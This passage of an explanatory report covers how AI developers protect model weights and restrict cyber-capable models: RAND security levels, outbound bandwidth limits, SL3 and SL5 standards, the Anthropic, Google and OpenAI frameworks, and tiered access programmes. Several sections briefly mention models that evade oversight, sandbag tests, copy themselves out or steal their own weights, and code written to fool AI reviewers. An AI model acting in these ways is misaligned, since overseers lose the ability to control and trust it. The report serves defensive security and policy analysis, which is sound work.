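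Hardware and supply-chain checks look for components altered before delivery. The SL5 standard calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. Traffic on an encrypted link between two sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Inspecting everything this thoroughly is hard, and a dangerous part can be cheap and look ordinary. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

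### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because weights are so large, a developer can also protect them by limiting the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. An intruder who defeats every other control would still have to copy the files out through this narrow channel. The time required is:

time in seconds = size of the weights in bits ÷ outbound rate in bits per second

Suppose Heron's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

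The limit also slows legitimate output, but text is small. The last column below assumes four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Text that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | About 310 million tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | About 3 million tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | About 31,000 tokens |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | About 3,100 tokens |

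If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, a limit of 1 megabit a second allows about 600 answers at once. That might be enough for a company's own researchers but far too little for a popular public service, which may help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them.

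A delay of 93 days is useful only if someone notices the theft in that time. RAND reports that most advanced intruders, such as state hackers, remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. To keep one terabyte from leaving within two years, the limit would have to be about 127 kilobits a second. For this reason, the SL5 standard requires hardware to enforce the limit and the developer to set it low enough to make theft impractical even if nobody detects the attempt. The standard does not yet specify a rate.

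A thief can also shrink the files by storing each weight less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. A copy a quarter of the size would take 23 days to move instead of 93. The theft would also take 23 days if four sites held the same weights and the thief took a different quarter from each. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the control depends on the model being much larger than its legitimate output. If a future model had dangerous abilities but took up only ten gigabytes, a thief could copy it in 22 hours at 1 megabit a second.

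Some attacks avoid the limit. An employee can carry out a disk, and an intruder can use or sabotage the model where it is without copying anything. Customers may also be able to train another model on its answers, which copies some of its ability without access to the weights. The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. Sending out a two-kilobyte piece of code that describes a better training method would take less than a fiftieth of a second.

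### Anthropic's controls in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added more than 100 security controls to those it already had. It organised its defences around six kinds of attack:

- compromise of employees' devices
- compromise of suppliers
- physical intrusion
- attacks on cloud systems
- users expanding limited access into broader access
- copying data out

The main additions included two-party approval for access to weights, approved-software lists on company devices, and stricter review of code changes. Security and closely related roles made up 5.2% of Anthropic's staff, within the 5–10% the company had expected to need.

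Anthropic described its limits on outbound bandwidth as preliminary and as the most experimental of its main controls. RAND's benchmark does not include hardware-enforced limits of this kind until SL4. Anthropic's limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, though the company expected them to be over time. Setting them had already improved its ability to detect intruders, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

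Anthropic designed the package to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups that attack widely without singling out a target. It left out states that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic said this was because further testing should confirm that the model would not significantly increase these groups' ability to do harm. This reasoning is reasonable for a state that already has a weapons programme, but less so for one that might leak the stolen model or pass it on.

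The package also did not aim to stop theft by "sophisticated" insiders, although two-party approval still made it harder for them. Anthropic's definition covers any insider who has continuing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so the target excluded the employees best placed to steal the model. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception, so Anthropic's goal was lower than SL3 on this point.

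In another trade-off, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, to keep engineers productive. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to fool AI reviewers, and that even the best available detection methods do not work against sophisticated attackers.

### The standards of 2026

RAND's 2024 benchmarks were suggestions, and RAND said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. In August 2026 it published more formal requirements for one level. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, covering 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency, which many security teams already use. It designed them to be introduced in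 stages over six to twelve months, so a developer's alert threshold has to leave at least that much time to put them in place.

A detailed list like this helps auditors because it is much easier to check whether a company has 262 controls than whether it could keep out a criminal syndicate. But a longer list also makes it more tempting to treat completing it as the goal. RAND warned in 2024 that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses.

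The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. This version has 43 controls, fewer than there are for SL3, because it covers only the work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing a screening programme. A full SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

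The design has two zones. The weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", sealed-off groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Training the model, running it and studying its internals all happen there. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves. Neither zone is connected to the internet, but staff can experiment more freely in the outer network. Code that an AI system writes for a research experiment runs in the outer network, in a confined space away from the weights.

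The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. A pair of interlocking doors controls entry. A company cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre to this standard. Adding new security features to chips takes even longer, because the features need years of development and the company has to influence the chipmaker's plans early.

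Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, so they require staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that would exceed the outbound limit. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange a lot of data. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and they ask whether that gives real assurance compared with government approval. They also acknowledge that the first version has no measures aimed specifically at an AI system that tries to steal its own weights, although many of its defences against states would help.

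### Protecting the ideas behind a model

Even perfect weight security would not stop a competitor from stealing the methods that made the model good. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to these methods. They estimate the methods' value from the history of language models between 2012 and 2023, when better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief who obtains several years of unpublished improvements could save a great deal of time and money.

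Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can reveal one over dinner or in a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors. The experts they consulted considered those that exploit people or weaknesses in a company's processes highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

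Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. They define five insight levels that correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. The fourth and fifth may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

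A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. It might adopt level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. But it cannot treat the two as completely separate, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### Research speed and government help

The lower levels slow research relatively little, since much of SL1 and SL2 is standard practice at well-run technology companies. RAND expects SL4 and above to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless a company sharply cut the number of people with authorised access, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software interfaces reduce the conflict between security and research, because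 they let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

A company could also lose its customers by adopting SL5. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether a company could keep running a model for users at this level. The standard she later co-wrote allows internal use but bans all outside connections, so a company could not sell access to a protected model over the internet. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, which would get more of a model's value from using it internally. For a company that depends on sales to the public, SL5 in this form would be extremely expensive.

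Thiergart also warned that the strict compartmentalisation common in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. This is a serious problem for the higher insight levels, since compartmentalisation is their main defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that the conflict between security and productivity is probably greater for insights than for weights, because protecting insights restricts everyday conversation and documents as well as a set of files. No one has published a good measurement of how much any of these measures would slow research, so the argument relies on the judgement of people who know the industry.

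If the slowdown is large, the only company to adopt SL5 could fall behind less careful competitors, but a company with weak security may lose its lead if someone steals its model weights. The task force proposes preparing the slow parts now and postponing the most disruptive restrictions until a company decides it needs them. Starting early makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years. Postponing changes to working habits is riskier, because the company would then have to change how its researchers work within six months.

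In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard supports this view in several places. Government agencies have access to stronger encryption devices than private companies can normally buy, a programme of trusted chip suppliers, and legal powers and information for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues call their own screening scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

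Companies cannot simply adopt the government's existing procedures. Thiergart considered US security clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many technical staff who are not US citizens. She proposed reusing government capabilities where possible and building new systems where necessary. She also suggested that governments could reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity.

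Government help is less reassuring if the company's own government is the threat. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. But it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

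## Which capabilities call for which protection

RAND's levels describe the attackers that a set of defences should stop. A developer still has to decide which attackers a particular model needs protection from, and the frontier safety frameworks base that decision on the model's capabilities. The reasoning takes several steps, and someone can reasonably accept one step but reject the next.

### From capability to security level

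A thief gets the model without its deployment safeguards, so the developer has to judge the danger of theft by what the model can do without them.

Attackers differ in skill, so each security level stops only some of them. They also differ in what they would gain from a model. A state with a long-running biological weapons programme would learn little from a model that helps beginners make a known pathogen, but a small extremist group might learn enough to succeed where it would otherwise have failed. A model that automates AI research would be worth a great deal to the state and almost nothing to the extremists.

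Protection should stop the attackers whose success would cause unacceptable harm. What counts as unacceptable is a value judgement, and companies set the threshold differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure.

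If this is right, the required security level follows from the capability. The developer works out who could do unacceptable harm with a stolen copy, identifies the most skilled attacker among them, and chooses a level that should stop that attacker. Google reasons this way about biological weapons. It expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help, and it doubts that they are as capable of stealing weights as a major criminal syndicate. It therefore recommends a security level below SL3.

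This argument for a lower level of protection assumes that thieves skilled enough to steal the model would keep it to themselves. But a syndicate could sell its copy to people who could never have stolen it, or a spy agency could lose control of its own. Google lists leaks among the dangers in the same passage, and a leak would make the model available to the people Google is worried about, no matter who stole it.

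Google also weighs security against its cost, mainly slower innovation. In simplified form, the comparison is:

yearly benefit of a higher level = fall in the yearly chance of theft × added harm if someone steals the model

In a hypothetical case, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2% and costs $60 million a year. If a theft would add $500 million of harm, the move isn't worth it because the expected benefit is only $40 million a year, but if a theft would add $5 billion, the benefit rises to $400 million and the move is clearly worth it.

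The added harm is the difference between what attackers could do with the stolen model and what they could do without it, and most of the hard cases depend on this difference.

### The current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to classify Astra.

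The first table gives the thresholds, slightly shortened.

| Capability | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
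| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | No separate threshold | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattack | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: the threshold Astra reached |
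| Automated AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
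| Harmful manipulation | None | Exploratory: can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding harm on a severe scale | None |
| Evading oversight | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | No threshold; OpenAI is still researching this risk |

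In the table of protections, "own" marks protections a company plans or requires for itself, and "field" marks those it recommends to all frontier developers.

| Capability | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Own: ASL-3 protections or better, including filters with exemptions for trusted users. Field: precautions against opportunistic theft | Field: SL2+. Own: tested safeguards and a safety case before release | Own: High security controls, and High misuse safeguards before release |
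| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Own: at least ASL-3 protections, covering more uses. Field: roughly SL4 | No separate rule | Own: halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards |
| Cyberattack | None | Field: SL2+. Own: as for biological weapons | Own, at High: as for known weapons, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Own, at Critical: halt |
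| Automated AI research | Own: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review. Field: roughly SL4 | Field: SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation. Own: tested safeguards and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Own, at High: High security controls. Own, at Critical: halt |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Field: SL2+. Own: as for biological weapons | None |
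| Evading oversight | Own: report on models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring. Field: a strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage | No recommended level. Own: periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable | Own: if a model is High in another category, its safeguards must withstand this behaviour |

SL2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to SL2, to counter insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

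OpenAI's two blanks need a qualification, because the company has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

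### How firmly the rules bind

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it commits to itself. For novel weapons, it thinks the industry would probably need security roughly at SL4, which should stop standard operations by state agencies. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it did not design to stop states that specifically target the company. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It describes the goals in its public safety roadmap as ambitious targets, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress towards them.

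Google presents its security levels as the minimum for the whole field. It can still develop or release a model with less than the recommended security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because other companies apply the same security to similar models. The review before an external release is stricter, since someone inside Google must first find the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI uses the strictest language, with words such as "require" and "halt", but its High security standard is a list of practices, including multi-factor login, layered defences and independent audits. Because OpenAI names no RAND level or class of attacker, an auditor could check every item without learning whether the practices would stop a criminal syndicate from getting the weights. OpenAI also promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but gives no values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness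 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The other two frameworks have the same gap. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures in RAND's benchmarks. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A tighter rule would pair each threshold with a test that the developer could fail. For example, it could require that a hired team of a stated skill be unable to reach the weights in a stated number of weeks. None of the three frameworks sets such a pass mark for weight security.

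Astra was the first test of OpenAI's halt rule. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still planning the revision when Astra's results came in. It paused only the work that fell short of its strengthened security requirements. In its announcements that August and September, OpenAI mentioned better protection and encryption for the weights but did not set out a Critical standard for weight security to match the published list for High. OpenAI could argue that the strengthened requirements were that standard. On a stricter reading of the rule, all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written one.

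### Why the measures differ

Filters can prevent much biological misuse because dangerous requests cover only a small part of biology. A developer can block questions about making and spreading dangerous pathogens while answering most other biology questions, and can exempt trusted researchers. Anthropic plans roughly this approach for known weapons.

Anthropic also used the nature of the biological threat to justify its decision that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) than from theft. This argument is fair if the thief keeps the model, because one more user adds little to a danger that depends on thousands. But if the thief publishes the weights, thousands of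 people get an unguarded model, and the developer can't patch it as it could patch a jailbreak.

For novel weapons, Anthropic is worried about a single team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, so the argument from numbers doesn't apply. The model would replace a specialist such a team lacks, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. A single theft by such a team could be enough, which helps explain why Anthropic's recommendation rises to roughly SL4.

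In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skills. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it or fix it, and a defender may need a working exploit to prove the flaw is serious. A filter that blocked all such work would stop many of the people the model could help most, so developers rely more on checking who the user is.

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm if the weights were stolen. It therefore considers weight security above SL2+ probably not worth the loss of innovation. This assumes that defenders adapt quickly, which they don't always do, as the unpatched software behind the LastPass breach shows.

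OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that advances in AI currently give defenders a brief and possibly temporary advantage, which they should use to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. A thief who stole the best model would end that advantage early, which is a reason to guard the weights of models with strong cyber skills more strictly. Because these skills are valuable to defenders, developers have good reason to give more defenders access through their own service while keeping the weights secure.

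A model that can break into hardened systems might also get past the barriers and monitoring its developer has placed around it. OpenAI warns that this could compromise its ability to track every other risk. Cyber is the only category in which OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level before large-scale internal use.

States have reason to steal the weights of a model that can automate AI research, because whoever holds the model can use it to build better ones. Google fears that a thief with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds. It recommends only SL3 for a model that has sped up research without fully automating it, because it expects most of the speedup to come from systems and workflows built around the model, which a thief of the weights wouldn't get. It recommends SL4 for a model that fully automates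 research, despite the cost.

By the frameworks' own logic, SL4 looks too low for a model that could do the work of a whole AI company. Such a model would be an obvious target for a leading state's top-priority operations, which SL4 is not meant to stop. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even users backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by stealing the model, yet it expects this to mean security roughly at SL4. The most likely explanation is that SL5 is still years away. Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it does not expect existing methods to be enough.

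The companies disagree about whether to have a threshold for manipulation. Google thinks the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so it recommends SL2+ and calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, which include harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow harm is easier to respond to only if someone notices it, and a gradual change in people's beliefs is hard to trace to one model.

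Weight security does little about a model that evades oversight, because such a model is dangerous even if nobody steals it. Containment, monitoring and review of the code it writes are more useful. Stealth also affects every other row of the tables, because a stealthy model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without being caught. OpenAI uses tests that overcome sandbagging, or else assumes a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

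### Four hard cases

Customers can't misuse a model that its developer never releases, but a thief can still take it. The theft could even do more harm than the theft of a released model, since nobody outside the company has anything comparable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI requires High security controls while a High model is still in development, and Google applies its security condition to further development as well as release. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, but this leaves a gap, because a model whose only new danger is biological doesn't have to appear until Anthropic releases it.

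Developers also keep versions without safeguards, such as the helpful-only models they use for testing. These need about the same protection against theft as the finished model, because they save a thief only the small expense of training the refusals out. The risk of misuse by staff is greater, since an employee with a login can ask the unguarded version for an exploit. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders for now. For automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would apply to everyone up to the chief executive, and mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. When outside testers get access to an unguarded version, the controls have to cover them too. OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work on Astra.

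Whether a thief can afford to use a stolen model for harm also depends on how much computing the harm requires. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a copy of Heron that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost less than $22 a day. A criminal gang could easily pay that to produce exploits, and a long conversation about a pathogen would cost less than a dollar. Only a state or a large company could afford to run ten thousand copies doing AI research, which would cost up to $79 million a year before the cost of training any new models. Newer models may cost more to run, but ten thousand copies would still cost far more than one.

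A high running cost therefore gives some protection against the misuse of automated research, but very little against the other dangers. This protection is also unreliable, because a thief who can't afford to run the model can sell it to someone who can, or keep it until computing gets cheaper.

The most contested case is a model only slightly more capable than open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do, may be small. Suppose attackers using the best open-weight model have a 30% chance of breaking into a hospital's network, and Heron would raise that to 33%. Expensive security against theft of Heron would then prevent an increase of only three percentage points.

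But this argument can be repeated for each new model. If ten successive models each add three points and each becomes freely available before the next arrives, the attackers' chance of success doubles to 60%, although no single model added much. The thresholds guard against this drift by using fixed baselines. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore reach a threshold even if an equally capable model is already freely available.

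All three companies also let present-day competitors affect the choice of protection. Google may accept lower security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This wording applies whether a rival has published its model's weights or only guarded them badly. If the weights are published, a thief has little reason to steal similar ones. If they are only badly guarded, thieves may not have obtained the capability yet, and a second company with equally poor security gives them another chance.

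OpenAI sets stricter conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

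A developer that lowers security because it has little or no lead over open-weight models might not be able to restore its defences before that lead grows. Its next model may be well ahead, and stronger controls take months to introduce.

### If rivals are careless

The same reasoning supports an objection to the whole scheme. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can steal the least protected one, so one careful company achieves little. Google largely agrees, writing that its recommended levels will work only if the entire field applies them. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

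Suppose three companies have equivalent models, each with an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 49%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 37%. If all three do so, it falls to 6%. The 37% is optimistic, because thieves who fail at the secure company may try harder at the others.

One reply is that companies' models often differ in capability. When one model is clearly ahead, thieves can't get the same capabilities elsewhere, so the leader's security determines most of the risk. Anthropic's policy reflects this. The company will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic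 risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed those protections.

Neither promise applies to the case between these two, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Anthropic would then only have to make a significant effort to match a rival's improvement if it could do so at similar or lower cost, and would not necessarily delay anything. The promises about delay also don't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. And Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead, even though the answer could set its work back by months.

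Weight security also has benefits that don't depend on how well rivals guard their models. Google points out that it protects against unauthorised changes to the weights and against a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. For example, an intruder who tampers with Heron harms Heron's customers.

The most direct reply is to make everyone meet the same standard. In its policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers, model hosts, and those who build on or use the models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic wants third parties to judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. It also suggests that companies under a credible shared regime would no longer need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, which would save them money and so give them a reason to join. But the saving would be limited, because each company would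 still have to defend itself against the strongest attacker outside the regime, which for automated AI research would probably be a state.

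## Deciding who may use which abilities

Even if nobody can steal a model, its developer has to decide what customers may do with it. Simply releasing or withholding the model works badly for hacking skills, because defenders of computer systems want the same abilities as attackers. Developers have therefore divided their users into access tiers. The public is in the lowest tier, and users must pass stricter checks to reach higher tiers, where they can use more of the model's abilities.

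### One model, several sets of limits

A developer can serve every tier with the same model weights by varying what its filters block. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has repaired its filters. Every request comes from an account, so the filters can check the account's tier and apply the rules for that tier. They would block a request for an exploit from an ordinary customer but allow the same request from an approved security firm.

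Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, running each one five times under each tier's filters. With the public settings, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised attack simulations, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

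Switching off a model's filters does not remove the refusals that the developer trained into its weights. OpenAI encountered this in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, which has had two tiers since August 2026. One tier, Daybreak Blue, gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters. OpenAI tested Sol on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with filters and 2.0% without them.

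OpenAI trained a second model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for professionals who do such work. The model completed 95.0%, and OpenAI offered it in a stricter tier, Daybreak Red.

A developer can also train one set of weights to treat users differently. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Designing the tiers

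The developer first has to choose which abilities to withhold. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, rebuilt in October 2026, sorts work partly by task and partly by target.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting security alerts | Anyone |
| Defense Access | Also investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Security teams protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws |
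| Red Team Access | Also penetration tests (attempts to break in with the owner's permission) and simulated attacks | Companies' and governments' own attack-testing teams, and security testing firms |
| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | A small number of organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |

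Anthropic still blocks some actions in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware. A filter can detect ransomware, but it can't determine whether the user has permission to attack a particular server, so the developer has to rely on what it knows about the user.

A company that applies to OpenAI's Daybreak must verify its business through Persona, an identity-checking firm, and OpenAI then runs its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Business verification makes it harder to apply with a fake company. Other requirements guard against stolen accounts. OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys from September 2026, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. By default, API requests to its most restricted cyber model must come from network addresses the customer has registered.

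None of this stops an approved user from breaking the rules, as contractors did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI limits the opportunity for this by leaving Daybreak off until a customer's administrator enables it for particular people or projects. It also restricts ordinary access to a customer's internal security work, so that an approved company can't pass the abilities on to its own customers. Security vendors and consultancies can apply to a separate partner programme.

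The developer needs records of what approved users do so that it can catch misuse. But a log of a penetration test may describe exactly how to break into a bank, so attackers would have reason to steal it. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it retain data for monitoring, with an exception for some organisations that already have approval to use its strongest models without retention. It plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic maintains its safeguards against misuse.

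The risk of misuse also grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has a 0.1% chance a year of employing a rogue user or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. This is a good reason to start with a small group and widen access as monitoring improves, or as defenders fix the flaws that a rogue user could exploit.

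Revoking access is technically easy because the developer runs the service. When an OpenAI customer changes a project's settings, the change should take effect within about 15 minutes. But the developer first has to notice the misuse, and revoking an account doesn't delete an exploit that the user has already saved.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's April 2026 decision about Claude Mythos Preview was an early and unusually strict use of these ideas. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million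 times without catching it. Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks as of July 2026, so the restriction seems to have followed from what the model found rather than from a written rule.

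In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries and working in fields such as power, water and health care (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). Anthropic widened access again in October, when it merged Glasswing into the programme in the table and moved existing members to the Specialized tier.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high severity. These numbers are probably too low because the partner data came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

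Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October, about 7% of the number of flaws found. The share of flaws fixed could be higher, since one patch can fix several and companies may not report every fix. Still, two days after announcing the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

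### Daybreak, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has more often released a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. In April 2026 it required users to apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, and by GPT-5.5 it offered three levels of access: the public model, the same model with more permissive settings for verified defenders, and a special cyber model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company in June to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were.

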